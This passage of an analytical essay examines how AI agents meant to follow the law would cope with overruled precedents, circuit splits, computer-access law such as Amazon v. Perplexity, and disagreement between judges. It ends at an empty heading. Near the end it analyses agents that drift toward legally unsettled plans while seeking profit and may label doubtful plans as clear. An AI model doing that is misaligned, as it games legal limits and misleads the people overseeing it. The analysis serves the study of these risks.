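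The U.S. Supreme Court narrowed *Humphrey's Executor* for decades before overruling it. In 1935, the Court had reasoned that the FTC exercised no executive power. It applied the decision once more in 1958, to a body that handled war claims. In 1988, it remarked that the FTC's powers would now count as executive at least to some degree, and in 2010 and 2020 it refused to extend the precedent to new situations. In 2026, the Court said of the precedent that its later cases had "all but limited it to its facts". A list of overruled cases would not have shown this narrowing, so an agent that relied on one in 2024 would have had no warning that the precedent was weakening.

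An overruling can also undermine decisions it does not name. *A President Unbound*, on the *California Law Review*'s website, argues that *Slaughter* "effectively overruled" cases besides *Humphrey's Executor*.

Sometimes the Court announces that it gave up a precedent years ago. Under *Lemon v. Kurtzman* (1971), judges decided whether a government action unconstitutionally supported religion by looking at the action's purpose and effect. A school district in Bremerton, Washington, suspended a football coach who prayed on the field after games because it feared appearing to endorse his religion. The Court ruled for the coach in *Kennedy v. Bremerton School District* (2022), saying that it had "long ago abandoned" *Lemon* and that the district and the appeals court had overlooked this. Yet no majority had ever expressly overruled *Lemon*, so there was no recorded date on which it stopped being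 law.

### Following a precedent that may soon fall

American lower courts must follow a Supreme Court precedent that directly applies, even if later decisions seem to have undermined it, until the Supreme Court overrules it. In *Rodriguez de Quijas v. Shearson/American Express* (1989), investors sued their broker despite having agreed to take disputes to arbitration. A 1953 Supreme Court precedent allowed them to sue, but the appeals court thought later decisions had made it obsolete and sent them to arbitration. The Supreme Court also thought the precedent was wrong and overruled it, but said the appeals court should have left to the Supreme Court "the prerogative of overruling its own decisions". In *Agostini v. Felton* (1997), the Court repeated the rule and added that lower courts should not conclude that recent cases have overruled an earlier one by implication.

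Judges who follow this rule may knowingly give a judgment that the Supreme Court will reverse. In the party spending case, Judge Amul Thapar of the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, thought the limits should be struck down but accepted that *Colorado II* still bound the court, according to Wikipedia's article *National Republican Senatorial Committee v. FEC*. The FEC's *National Republican Senatorial Committee et al v. Federal Election Commission et al* records that the Supreme Court then reversed the judgment. *Chevron* put lower courts in the same position for years. The Supreme Court had not deferred to an agency under that decision since 2016, but acknowledged in *Loper Bright* that lower courts were "bound by even our crumbling precedents". The *Bremerton* case fits this rule badly, because the Supreme Court faulted an appeals court for overlooking an abandonment that no majority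 had formally declared.

Interim orders make it harder to determine the current law. The Supreme Court issues these temporary orders while a case continues, often with little or no explanation. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) describes what happened after President Trump fired members of several independent agencies in 2025. A trial court relied on *Humphrey's Executor* to reinstate a member of the National Labor Relations Board. In May 2025, the Supreme Court suspended that ruling, saying the government was likely to show that the board exercised considerable executive power.

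In July, in *Trump v. Boyle*, the Court suspended a similar ruling about another agency. It said that its interim orders do not finally decide the legal question but do "inform how a court should exercise its equitable discretion in like cases". In August, Justice Gorsuch, joined by Justice Kavanaugh, wrote in another case that lower-court judges may disagree with the Court's decisions but are never free to defy them.

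In September 2025, the federal appeals court in Washington considered whether FTC commissioner Rebecca Slaughter could keep her job while her case continued. According to the Congressional Research Service, the judges held that *Humphrey's Executor* controlled the case, since William Humphrey had also been an FTC commissioner, and that the government had "no likelihood of success". Twenty days later, the U.S. Supreme Court suspended her reinstatement in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2025) without giving reasons. For nine months, *Humphrey's Executor* was still formally the law, while the commissioner it protected was out of office.

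### Conduct before the change

When a court overrules a precedent, the new rule usually applies to what people have already done. Virginia once taxed the pensions of retired federal employees but not those of its own retirees. After the Supreme Court held in 1989 that states could not do this, the federal pensioners sought refunds. In *Harper v. Virginia Department of Taxation* (1993), the Court ruled that once it applies a rule of federal law to the parties before it, courts must apply that rule in every case still open, whether the events took place before or after the rule was announced. States may choose to apply a new rule of their own law only to the future.

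Courts can change even the law of murder retroactively. Under an old common-law rule, a killing was murder only if the victim died within a year and a day. Wilbert Rogers stabbed a man in Tennessee who died about 15 months later. The state's highest court abolished the rule and applied the change to Rogers. In *Rogers v. Tennessee* (2001), the US Supreme Court upheld his conviction by five votes to four. It said that under the Constitution, courts may expand criminal liability retroactively unless the change is "unexpected and indefensible" in view of earlier law, and many states had already dropped this rule.

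Courts also soften the consequences for people who relied on precedent in good faith. In *Davis v. United States* (2011), Alabama police arrested Willie Davis during a traffic stop, handcuffed him and then searched the car, where they found a gun. Binding precedent in their circuit allowed the search. While Davis was appealing, the Supreme Court held in another case that such searches were unconstitutional. In Davis's case, the Court accepted that the new rule applied and that the search had violated his rights. But it let the prosecution keep the evidence, because excluding it would punish officers for following the law as their courts had stated it. The Court thus treated whether an act was unlawful as a separate question from whether the person who did it deserves a sanction.

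Changes like the one in *Rogers* are less of a problem for the settled-core reply than they first appear, because overruling often changes the label or penalty for an act without making the act permissible. The Tennessee court changed which stabbings count as murder, but stabbing someone was already a crime under the old rule. In *R v Jogee* (2016), the UK Supreme Court likewise decided that the law on accomplices to murder had been wrong for more than thirty years. Someone who helped with a crime while foreseeing that a companion might kill was no longer guilty of murder on that ground alone. An agent asked to help with an armed burglary would have had to refuse both before and after the decision.

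### Tracking the law instead of a snapshot

A developer could train an agent on the law as it stood on a certain date, or have the agent look up the law each time it acts. Advocates of legal alignment favour having the agent look up the law, because the developer then does not have to update the target. Kolt and colleagues also count revision as an advantage, because the public can influence the institutions that change the law as conditions change and people debate the effects of existing laws. Legal systems also contain rules for changing their own rules. Experiments are needed to determine whether language models reliably notice that a court has overruled a case.

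Tracking the law as it changes is a good answer to the complaint that case law changes. An agent fixed to the law of May 2022 would still treat *Roe* as binding, and nobody proposes to build one that way. Tracking also suits a target that changes as rarely as Pew's figures suggest, since a search would return the same answer on most days.

But an overruling can leave the law unclear. In Wisconsin, an 1849 statute appeared to ban nearly all abortions, but *Roe* had made it unenforceable. Clinics stopped providing abortions after *Dobbs* overruled *Roe*. They resumed in 2023 after a trial judge ruled that the statute did not cover consensual abortions, and in July 2025 the state's highest court held 4–3 that later legislation had replaced the statute. For three years, an AI agent that had read every current legal text might still not have known whether booking an abortion appointment meant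 helping with a crime.

Tracking also doesn't settle what an agent should do when lawyers expect the law to change. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that an agent should predict how a court would decide, but the prediction depends on which court. Suppose that in March 2025 a White House official asked an agent to draft the letter dismissing Slaughter. A trial court would follow *Humphrey's Executor* and call the dismissal illegal, while the Supreme Court would probably allow it, and both later ruled that way. An agent that followed existing precedent would have refused to help with an act that turned out to be lawful. If it had instead predicted the Supreme Court's ruling, it would have helped, but it might then have wrongly drafted letters dismissing the governors of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, whose protection the Court upheld on the same day that it decided *Slaughter*.

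The rule for lower courts, which treats a precedent as binding until the top court overrules it, seems the better model. If agents follow it, they will usually agree with one another, their developers can check their work, and the courts remain in charge of changing the law. An agent will sometimes refuse to do what a later court permits, but users can often reduce this problem by suing before they act, as the party committees did over their spending limits. When the expected change would make the law stricter, an agent can prepare by taking precautions, such as asking the laptop's owner for permission.

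The remaining problem is who is responsible for conduct that was lawful when the agent did it. Suppose a state's highest court rules that a repair shop may send goods to a specialist without asking the customer. In January, the shop's agent relies on this ruling to send a laptop away, and the laptop disappears. In December, the court overrules its decision and requires permission in every case. If the new rule applies to past conduct, the shop has to pay. It may then blame the developer, who will reply that the agent correctly applied the law as it stood in January.

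Human repairers run the same risk, and insurance can cover it. But if all the shops' agents ran on one model and relied on the same ruling, one decision could expose every shop to claims from every customer whose laptop was missing. If the developer used the record for further training, it would also have to choose how to grade the agent's January decision. Marking it wrong would teach the agent to distrust settled precedent, so it makes more sense to grade each act by the law in force at the time, much as the Court treated the Alabama police.

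## The record of conflict between courts: no single common law

Grading an agent by the law in force at the time assumes only one law was in force. If a repair shop in Ohio sends a laptop to a specialist in Kentucky, the two states may have opposite rules about permission on the same day, and no higher court has to reconcile them.

### Separate common laws

For almost a century, US federal courts acted as if there were a single American common law. *Swift v. Tyson* (1842) let federal judges decide many common-law questions for themselves when citizens of different states sued each other, instead of following the state's courts. State and federal courts in the same state could therefore give different answers, and litigants chose the court that favored them. For example, a Kentucky taxi company had an exclusive contract at a railway station that the Kentucky courts would not have enforced.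 Its owners re-formed it as a Tennessee company, sued a rival in federal court, and won in the Supreme Court in 1928.

*Erie Railroad Co. v. Tompkins* (1938) ended this practice. Harry Tompkins lost an arm when something sticking out from a passing train, apparently a door, struck him as he walked beside a railway line in Pennsylvania. Pennsylvania's courts would have treated him as a trespasser, to whom the railway owed almost no care. Federal judges applied a more generous rule, and a jury awarded him $30,000. The Supreme Court reversed the judgment. Justice Brandeis wrote, "There is no federal general common law," and federal judges have since had to follow each state's courts on such questions.

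The highest court of each state now has the last word on that state's common law, and two such courts can impose conflicting duties. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the California Supreme Court held that a therapist whose patient threatens to kill someone must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim, which may mean warning her. The Texas Supreme Court refused to create a duty to warn in *Thapar v. Zezulka* (1999), because a state confidentiality statute let psychiatrists report a threat to the police but not to the person threatened. An AI agent that screened a psychiatrist's messages would have to determine which state's law applied before deciding whom to alert.

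Courts in common-law countries treat one another's decisions as persuasive but not binding. In *Murphy v Brentwood* (1990), the House of Lords held that a homeowner could not recover his financial loss from a council that had carelessly approved defective foundations. New Zealand's courts allowed such claims. When a New Zealand council appealed to the Privy Council in London, the Privy Council let New Zealand keep its rule and described the common law's ability to adapt to different countries as one of its strengths.

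### How often federal courts split

Federal law has a single top court that can make it more uniform, but the US Supreme Court decides very few cases. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Court of Appeals* (2026), it decided 68 argued cases in its 2024 term, while the twelve regional courts of appeals published 3,420 precedential opinions in the 2025 fiscal year, about fifty times as many. Where the Supreme Court has not ruled, the first panel to publish an answer normally settles the question for its circuit, so a region's law can depend for decades on which panel happened to publish first.

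The Congressional Research Service lists 97 appeals decisions from 2025 that openly disagreed with another circuit on a key question and still stood in July 2026. That is less than 3% of published opinions. The count leaves out disagreements that the judges did not acknowledge or that concerned topics of little interest to Congress. It may also include some differences that would not change the outcome of any case.

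Some of the conflicts are old. One of the 97 concerns whether two struggling newspapers need the Attorney General's written consent to share operations without breaking antitrust law. The Ninth Circuit said in 2025 that they do, contradicting a Washington appeals court's 1976 decision, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case. Other conflicts have more than two sides. The circuits have at least four approaches to deciding when a federal judge may turn away a lawsuit that seeks both damages and a declaration of the parties' rights.

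Many splits would make no difference to an agent's conduct. Nine of the 97 concern questions of civil procedure, such as who must prove that a lawsuit is in the right district, which arise only after somebody has sued. The 28 on criminal law and procedure and the seven on firearms are more worrying, because some determine who goes to prison.

The Supreme Court leaves most splits between circuits unresolved. Beim and Rader (2019), in *Legal Uniformity in American Courts*, traced the splits that arose between 2005 and 2013 and identified every circuit and case involved. The Supreme Court resolved a third of them, each within three years of its start. The other two-thirds kept producing lawsuits, and their chance of being resolved did not rise with time. An AI developer should therefore plan for a new split to be permanent.

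The subject of a split also affects whether the Court resolves it. *Which Splits?*, an article in the *California Law Review*, cites Beim and Rader's finding that the Court was about 31% more likely to resolve splits over economic activity than splits over criminal procedure. The article estimates that conflicts between lower courts make up about half of the Court's docket, although the Congressional Research Service says the share is usually nearer 70%. On either figure, the Court settles between 30 and 50 such cases a year. Its capacity has also shrunk. *Iron-ing Out Circuit Splits* reports that the Court granted review in 141 cases in 1990 and 99 in 2000, while the appeals courts' caseload grew.

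### When an agent logs in for its user

An agent that shops or books travel through its user's accounts has to deal with the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, the main US computer-crime statute. Decisions on it interpret a statute, so they are not common law in the strict sense. They still show how courts of equal rank come to disagree, and if anything they understate the problem, because the judges at least share an official text and a higher court.

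The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act punishes anyone who obtains information by intentionally accessing a computer without authorization, or who "exceeds authorized access". In 2010 the Eleventh Circuit, which includes Florida, upheld the conviction of a Social Security employee who was allowed to use a database for work but looked up acquaintances in it. The First, Fifth and Seventh Circuits also read the phrase broadly. In 2012 the Ninth Circuit, which includes California, held that the statute does not cover misuse of information that a person is allowed to see, and the Second, Fourth and Sixth Circuits later agreed. From 2012 to 2021, the same search could be a federal crime in Florida but not in California.

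In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court chose the narrow reading by six votes to three. A Georgia police sergeant had taken money to look up a licence plate in a police database. Justice Barrett wrote for the majority that a person exceeds authorized access only by entering parts of a computer that are off limits to them, such as particular files or databases. The sergeant was allowed into the database, so his motive was irrelevant. Barrett compared the test to a gate that is either up or down, but a footnote left open whether a contract or policy can close the gate or only a technical barrier can.

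That question matters for AI agents because many websites forbid them in their terms of use. The nearest precedent is *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), in which a company collected users' data from Facebook with their permission. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains that the Ninth Circuit held that Facebook could revoke the company's access by letter, even though users had shared their passwords. A federal trial court in Delaware, in the Third Circuit, reached a similar conclusion when Ryanair sued the travel site Booking.com for collecting fares from the airline's website. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press reports that the judge found the statute covers even information anyone could get with a free account, once the site's owner has sent a letter telling the visitor to stop, but overturned a jury verdict for Ryanair because it had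 not proved the required $5,000 in losses. Ryanair appealed on the losses.

Courts first applied these rules to an AI agent in *Amazon v. Perplexity*. Perplexity makes Comet, a web browser with an assistant that can buy things on Amazon through the user's account. Amazon told Perplexity to stop, tried to block the assistant, and sued in November 2025. In March 2026, a federal trial judge in California ordered Perplexity to keep the assistant out of password-protected accounts while the case continued. According to Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law by Accessing Amazon* (2026), the ruling meant that continued access might be illegal even if the user had given the agent permission.

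The Ninth Circuit lifted the order on August 4, 2026. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) explains the court's reasoning. The browser on the user's computer fetches the page from Amazon. The assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions about where to click. Because Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's, the court concluded that the user, not Perplexity, accesses Amazon. It also ruled out the assistant itself, because the statute "contemplates access by a person". The judges added that the same words define a crime, so courts should resolve doubts against liability. Amazon asked the full court to rehear the case, and MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court left the ruling in place in September.

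This ruling makes legality depend on how engineers build the product. If the agent ran on the developer's servers and contacted Amazon directly, as Power's computers had contacted Facebook, the result might be different even for the same user making the same purchase. Wilson Sonsini advises companies to avoid such direct connections. The law firm ZwillGen notes that the judges did not decide whether Perplexity lacked authorization, or whether a developer could be responsible for its agent under tort law. The case also involved an assistant that followed a user's orders. Johnson (2026), in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*, found no clear-cut answer in existing law for agents that break into systems on their own.

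A developer of law-following AI, which is meant to follow the rules that apply to humans, can learn even less from the decision. A human assistant who kept logging in to customers' accounts after Amazon had forbidden it would closely resemble Power Ventures. The Ninth Circuit avoided that comparison by treating the AI assistant as a tool. The developer can learn from this who might be liable, but not whether the agent should stop when a website's operator tells it to.

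The Ninth Circuit's decision binds trial courts in only nine states and two Pacific territories. The Delaware judge could find it persuasive or ignore it. There is no circuit split over AI agents yet, since the Ninth Circuit was the first to rule, but the conditions for one exist. Nobody has doubted that the statute makes it a crime to break into a stranger's account with a stolen password. But agents will seldom be asked to do that. They will routinely log in to their own users' accounts, where the law is not settled.

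### Choosing whose law to follow

A developer has to tell the agent which courts' decisions to follow. Suppose that in 2015, while the circuits still disagreed about the computer-crime statute, an employee asked an agent to look up an acquaintance in her employer's database, against company policy. The table covers only that statute, with California as the example of the narrow reading and Florida as the example of the broad one.

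| Rule for the agent | User and server in California | User in California, server in Florida | User in Florida, server in California | User and server in Florida |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law of the user's place | Helps | Helps | Refuses | Refuses |
| Law of the place of effect | Helps | Refuses | Helps | Refuses |
| Strictest rule anywhere | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses |
| Common ground of all courts | Helps | Helps | Helps | Helps |

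Following the law where the user is would be the easiest rule to explain, and it treats the user as a citizen would expect. But users travel and can disguise their location, and the people the agent affects may live elsewhere. The rule also offers limited protection, since a prosecutor or plaintiff may be able to bring the case where the server is. In 2014 the Third Circuit threw out a hacker's conviction because prosecutors had tried him in New Jersey. He had been in Arkansas, his partner in California, and the servers in Texas and Georgia, so they could have tried him in several other places.

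The law of the place of effect protects the people the agent might harm. But the agent often cannot know where that place is, because a company may keep one customer's data in several states. Courts also disagree about when this law applies. Some states, including Alabama and Virginia, still generally apply the law of the place of injury in tort cases. New York abandoned that approach in *Babcock v. Jackson* (1963). The court let a passenger sue her driver over a crash in Ontario, although Ontario law barred the claim, because both were New Yorkers whose trip had begun in New York. An agent told to follow the ordinary rules on conflicts of law must therefore consult another body of case law that varies by state.

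An agent that follows the strictest rule complies with both laws when they differ only in how much they forbid. But this restricts people in more permissive places. In the first column, for example, the agent refuses a request that is lawful for everyone involved. One cautious court would in effect set the law for the whole country, or for the world if the developer counted foreign courts. Sometimes no rule is the strictest. If a patient makes a threat, warning the intended victim may breach confidentiality in Texas, while telling only the police may not be enough in California.

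Under the common-ground rule, the purest form of the settled-core reply, the agent refuses only what every court forbids. This gives agents the same limits everywhere, and a developer can test them against uncontroversial examples. But if even one court allows an act, agents everywhere no longer have to refuse it. In the last column, the agent therefore helps a Florida user commit what her own circuit called a federal crime.

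It seems best for the agent to start with the law where the user is, and to add the law where its action takes effect when it knows where that is and the possible harm is serious. A simple precaution, such as asking the laptop's owner, will sometimes make it unnecessary to choose between laws. The common-ground rule works better as a minimum for when the agent doesn't know where anyone is. This approach has no single fixed target, because the same agent would have to behave differently in Florida and California, and a developer would have to grade it differently in each.

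### One judge and every agent

A developer could avoid some of this by having every agent follow the most recent court ruling on a question. That would give a single district judge the power over all agents that O'Keefe and colleagues warn about. But in *Trump v. CASA* (2025), the Supreme Court held that federal judges probably may not issue orders that protect people beyond the parties to a case. Having a million agents follow one judge's opinion would restore that reach by technical means, and litigants would seek out sympathetic judges.

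O'Keefe and colleagues suggest a randomly drawn panel of district judges, which would make it much harder to shop for a judge. American courts already use something like it. When challenges to the same federal agency order are filed in several circuits, a lottery determines which circuit hears them. In 2021, the Sixth Circuit was drawn to hear the challenges to a vaccine-or-test rule for large employers.

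A panel would also reduce the influence of eccentric views, though by how much depends on how divided judges are. Suppose that 20% of district judges hold a minority view and that panel members vote independently. A single random judge gives the minority answer 20% of the time, a panel of three about 10%, and a panel of nine about 2%. If 40% hold the minority view, the figures are 40%, 35% and 27%. A panel therefore protects well against outliers but poorly against real disagreement, where a different panel might well produce the opposite answer for every agent in the country.

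It is also unclear which precedents the panel should apply. Judges from Florida and California are normally bound by the precedents of different circuits, and in 2015 they would have had to rule differently on the employee's search. Congress could free the panel from circuit precedent, but then agents would follow a national rule while the people they work for remained subject to the regional one. *Which Splits?* proposes that appeals courts send conflicts over statutes to the Supreme Court for mandatory review, which would serve both agents and the people they work for.

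Neither idea would unify the common law. After *Erie*, a panel of federal judges could only guess how Ohio's or Kentucky's highest court would rule on the laptop.

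## Court statistics on how often judges disagree

A randomly drawn panel would give AI agents stable answers only if most judges agreed on most questions. Official statistics on appeals suggest that they do, but studies comparing individual judges suggest that in some kinds of case they don't.

### Reversals and dissents

In the year to September 2025, the twelve regional federal courts of appeals ruled on the merits of 24,318 appeals, according to U.S. Courts, the federal judiciary's website. The reversal rate was 7.9% overall, 7.5% in criminal cases, 6.2% in appeals from government agencies, and 11.5% in private civil lawsuits other than prisoners' petitions.

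U.S. Courts counts an appeal as affirmed even if the judges reversed part of the decision, which makes these reversal rates too low. But the appeals court in Washington, D.C., reversed 153 of its 176 criminal cases that year, probably because the president had pardoned people convicted over the 2021 attack on the Capitol. Without those cases, the national reversal rate for criminal appeals falls from 7.5% to 5.4%.

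A judge may also affirm a decision without agreeing with it. On questions of fact, she normally asks only whether the trial judge's finding was reasonable. Workload seems to matter too. In 2002, a surge of cases from one federal agency began to reach the appeals courts, mostly in two circuits. Huang, in *Lightened Scrutiny*, found evidence that such burdens change the outcomes of appeals.

Federal appeals panels handle most cases briefly. According to U.S. Courts, they heard oral argument in only 23.8% of merits cases in 2025, and 85.9% of their decisions were unpublished, which generally means they don't bind later panels. Dissents are rare. In *Pitfalls of Empirical Studies*, a 2009 talk about his work as a judge on the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., Edwards said that about 90% of published appeals decisions are unanimous and that judges seldom dissent from unpublished ones.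 If that was still true in 2025, judges dissented in only about 1.4% of appeals (10% of the 14% with published decisions).

Some courts have higher rates. In a 2013 book on federal judges, Lee Epstein, William Landes and Richard Posner calculated that Edwards's court had a dissent rate of 4.6% between 1990 and 2007. In *The Behavior of Federal Judges* (2015), a review of the book, another judge of that court notes that this was the second-highest rate among the twelve courts.

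Even the US Supreme Court, which mostly takes questions that have already divided other judges, decided over 40% of its cases unanimously in the decade to about 2025, according to LexBlog. In the same period, the full Sixth Circuit was unanimous in only two of roughly 38 cases. Full appeals courts usually sit only to reconsider a panel's decision that some of their members dislike, so these cases are not typical of the circuit's cases as a whole.

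Dissent rates also depend on the habits of a court's members. In 2023 the Federal Circuit, which hears patent appeals, suspended Judge Pauline Newman, a frequent dissenter. Above the Law's *Federal Circuit Dissents Plummet After Pauline Newman's Ersatz Impeachment* (2026) quotes an analysis of almost 5,000 of the court's precedential opinions. The dissent rate averaged about 19% from 2005 to 2022, then fell to 10% in 2023 and 6% in 2024. The loss of Newman's own dissents explains only part of the drop, so her colleagues must also have dissented less, though patent law had not become correspondingly clearer.

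Judges have reasons to keep a disagreement private, since a dissent means extra work and may annoy colleagues, but they also have reasons to publicize it. Drawing on interviews with more than 25 federal appeals judges, Larsen and Devins (2026) describe in *The Judicial Voice on the Courts of Appeals* how some judges write for a national audience, perhaps hoping for promotion to the Supreme Court. They report that separate opinions are becoming more common, probably in part because appointments have become more polarized. A court may also want to look united. Crouch (2025) suggests that the Federal Circuit may have issued unanimous orders in politically charged litigation to protect itself from accusations of partisanship.

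### How many cases judges find hard

Edwards estimated that at least half of courts of appeals cases are easy, because the precedents are fairly clear and the issues are not new. In another 35–45%, both sides have a respectable argument, but one proves stronger on careful review. In the remaining 5–15%, a fair application of the law gives no clear answer. At the 2025 volume, that share would be about 1,200 to 3,600 appeals a year.

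Cardozo gave a similar account of New York's highest court almost ninety years earlier. In *Adherence to Precedent*, a lecture published in 1921, he said that a majority of its cases "could not, with semblance of reason, be decided in any way but one". In many others, he said, the rule was certain and only its application to the facts was doubtful. Cases that would shape future law made up a percentage "not large indeed, and yet not so small as to be negligible". He gave no number in that passage, but in *The Growth of the Law* (1924) he wrote that nine-tenths or more of cases had a predetermined outcome.

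These are impressions, and judges may like to think that the law decides their cases. But Cardozo admitted that a close case in his court might come out one way one week and the other way the next, since only seven of its ten judges sat at a time. He thought the court had to stand by such decisions anyway, because the law could not change with each week's membership.

In the 1921 lecture, "nine times out of ten" refers to how people behave. Cardozo thought that retroactive rulings seldom cause hardship because right-minded people would usually have acted the same way had they known the rule. His example was *MacPherson*, in which Buick's failure to inspect the wheel did not come from reading the cases and concluding that it owed nothing to its dealers' customers. This may not hold for law-following AI. An agent that looks up the law before it acts will often act differently depending on what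 it finds, so a court that later changes the rule will more often upset a choice based on it.

### Politics and the choice of judge

In 2006 Cass Sunstein and three colleagues compared how judges appointed by Democratic and Republican presidents voted in thousands of published appeals. In the politically contested fields they studied, Democratic appointees voted for the liberal side about 12 percentage points more often. The gap varied by subject and nearly vanished in criminal appeals. Judges also voted more predictably along party lines when presidents of the same party had appointed the whole panel. Epstein, Landes and Posner later found that ideology influenced judges most in the Supreme Court, less in the courts of appeals and least in trial courts.

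Edwards thinks such studies show very little. They usually leave out unpublished decisions, where agreement is most common, and they reduce complicated rulings to "liberal" or "conservative". The party of the appointing president is also a crude measure of a judge's views. Of 913 decisions by his court on agency actions between 2000 and 2008, only 41 drew a dissent, and in 22 of those the split did not follow party lines. He adds that some legal questions properly call for moral or political judgment, so a judge whose values affect the result may still be applying the law.

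Given the first two criticisms, the gap in published cases is probably larger than the gap across all appeals. The last criticism matters less to a developer, because an agent that has to predict the ruling must know who will be on the panel whether a judge's values are part of the law or an intrusion on it.

Experience does not necessarily make judges agree more often. In *Judicial Specialization and Deference in Asylum Cases*, Stobb and Kennedy studied more than 4,000 appeals decided between 2002 and 2017. They found that judges who had seen more asylum cases were more willing to challenge the government's decisions, and did so in line with their own policy preferences. The effect was especially strong on questions where doctrine calls for deference to the agency's expertise.

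The widest known disparities are between the immigration judges who first decide asylum claims. These judges work for the executive branch and sit alone, so no colleague can talk them out of an unusual view. *Refugee Roulette* (Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag, 2007) documented large differences in how often they granted asylum. In New York in 2003, among judges who had decided at least 50 claims from Chinese applicants, one granted 89% and another 2%. The other judges' rates were spread fairly evenly in between.

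Such disparities can exist even when appeals courts reverse few decisions. If an appeals court asks only whether a reasonable judge could have disbelieved an applicant, it may affirm a refusal that a colleague of the original judge would have decided the other way.

### Judges who never decide the same case

Grant rates alone do not show how often two judges would disagree, because only one judge hears each claim. In *Measuring Inconsistency, Indeterminacy, and Error in Adjudication*, Fischman (2014) worked out what the rates can show if the court assigns cases at random.

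Suppose judge A grants 80% of claims and judge B grants 20%, and both decide the same 100 claims. If B's 20 grants all fall among A's 80, they disagree about the other 60 claims that A grants. If B grants exactly the 20 claims that A refuses, they disagree about all 100. Their rate of disagreement is therefore between 60% and 100%.

If *p* and *q* are the two judges' grant rates, they must disagree in at least |*p* − *q*| of cases, because one of them grants that many more. Each disagreement involves one grant and one refusal, so the disagreement rate can be at most the smaller of their combined grant rate, *p* + *q*, and their combined refusal rate, 2 − *p* − *q*.

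| First judge's rate | Second judge's rate | Least possible disagreement | Greatest possible disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20% | 60% | 100% |
| 50% | 50% | 0% | 100% |
| 89% (highest New York asylum judge) | 2% (lowest) | 87% | 91% |
| 62% (Justice Ginsburg, liberal votes) | 29% (Justice Thomas, liberal votes) | 33% | 91% |

The second row matters most for reading court statistics, because two judges with identical rates may agree about everything or nothing. A study that finds no gap between their rates therefore has not shown that they are consistent. The last row can be checked because Supreme Court justices vote on the same cases. From 2000 to 2009, Ginsburg and Thomas disagreed in 41% of them, much closer to the lower limit than the upper. Fischman expects disagreement near the lower limit to be more common when the cases all concern one area of law, where judges tend to rank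 claims from strong to weak in the same order.

The method, applied to 2,593 of the Chinese asylum claims, shows that two randomly chosen New York judges would have disagreed about a randomly chosen claim between 27% and 52% of the time.

The same reasoning applies to the philosophers' dispute over indeterminacy. Judges A and B make 200 decisions on their 100 claims and disagree about at least 60 claims. If every claim has one right answer, at least 60 of the 200 decisions are wrong, an error rate of 30%. If neither judge ever errs, at least 60 of the claims must be open, meaning they have no single right answer. If 30 are open, the error rate is at least 15%. For the New York claims, at least 20% of decisions were wrong if every claim had a right answer, and the judges could have made no errors only if at least 84% of the claims were open. The grant rates do not show which combination of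 error and indeterminacy is true, so a follower of Dworkin and a sceptic could both accept them.

Fischman's figures include disagreements about facts as well as law. Two judges may interpret "well-founded fear of persecution" the same way and still disagree about whether to believe the applicant. Part of the disparity therefore comes from weighing testimony, which an AI agent would seldom have to do before acting. Agreement also doesn't show that judges are right. Two judges who made the same mistake in every case would be perfectly consistent, and adding a third who was always right would make the court less consistent but more accurate.

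### Which disputes reach a judge

All these figures describe disputes that somebody took to court. Priest and Klein's 1984 model explains why such disputes are unusually uncertain. Suppose the owner of the lost laptop claims $1,000 and a trial would cost each side $150. If both sides think she has a 90% chance of winning, she expects to end up with $750 from a trial, and the shop expects to lose $1,050. Both would do better to settle for any amount in between. But if she puts her chances at 80% and the shop puts them at 30%, she will accept no less than $650 and the shop will offer no more than $450, so they go to court.

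Clear cases therefore tend to settle. In the model's simplest form, the plaintiff wins about half of the cases that remain. On appeal, though, the side that lost below wins a reversal in fewer than one case in ten. Many appeals come from people with little to lose by trying, such as a convicted defendant who faces years in prison and has a publicly funded lawyer. This fits Cardozo and Edwards's belief that at least half of their cases were easy.

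Asylum applicants cannot settle with the government for a partial grant, but the claims Fischman studied were filtered in another way. They reached a judge only after the government had declined to grant them, which removed many of the claims that would most clearly have succeeded.

Court figures understate how settled everyday law is, but nobody knows by how much, because courts keep no record of dealings that cause no dispute, such as a shop returning a customer's laptop undamaged.

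### Agents that search for the edge

An AI agent may stray from settled law even if its users have ordinary aims, because it may look for the most profitable plan that is not clearly illegal. Competitors will already have copied many of the profitable plans that are clearly legal, but will have avoided some of the legally doubtful ones out of caution.

An invented example shows how searching more plans can make an agent more likely to choose a legally unsettled one. Suppose one available plan in twenty is legally unsettled and the agent excludes only plans that are clearly illegal. Clearly legal plans earn between $0 and $100, and unsettled ones between $0 and $120, with every amount equally likely. An agent that picks the highest-earning of 20 plans will choose an unsettled one about 21% of the time. An agent that picks from 1,000 will do so more than 99.9% of the time, even though the share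 of unsettled plans is the same and neither agent was told to look for loopholes.

A developer could counter this by making the agent count legal doubt against a plan. If the second agent deducted $25 from the value of every unsettled plan, it would almost never choose one. But the agent would have to recognize which plans are unsettled, and pressure to find profit gives it a reason to classify a doubtful plan as clear.

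*Legal Zero-Days* (2025), by Sadler and Sherburn, tested how well AI models can find flaws in the law. A zero-day in computer security is a flaw that attackers can exploit before the defenders know it exists, and the paper uses the term for undiscovered legal vulnerabilities. The models, tested in mid-2025, found the planted or known flaws in only 1.85% to 10% of attempts. Models have improved greatly since then, so those scores are a poor guide to what current systems can find. The models were also told to look for flaws, so the test didn't measure whether they drift towards them while pursuing some other goal.

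Court statistics cannot measure that drift, because they count disputes people have brought rather than plans an agent would choose. A developer could measure it more directly by taking a random sample of its agent's chosen plans and asking several lawyers, independently, whether each plan is legal. The lawyers would all judge the same plans, whereas New York's asylum judges heard different cases, so the developer could count disagreements instead of estimating a range.

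## Experiments on whether precedent moves human judges

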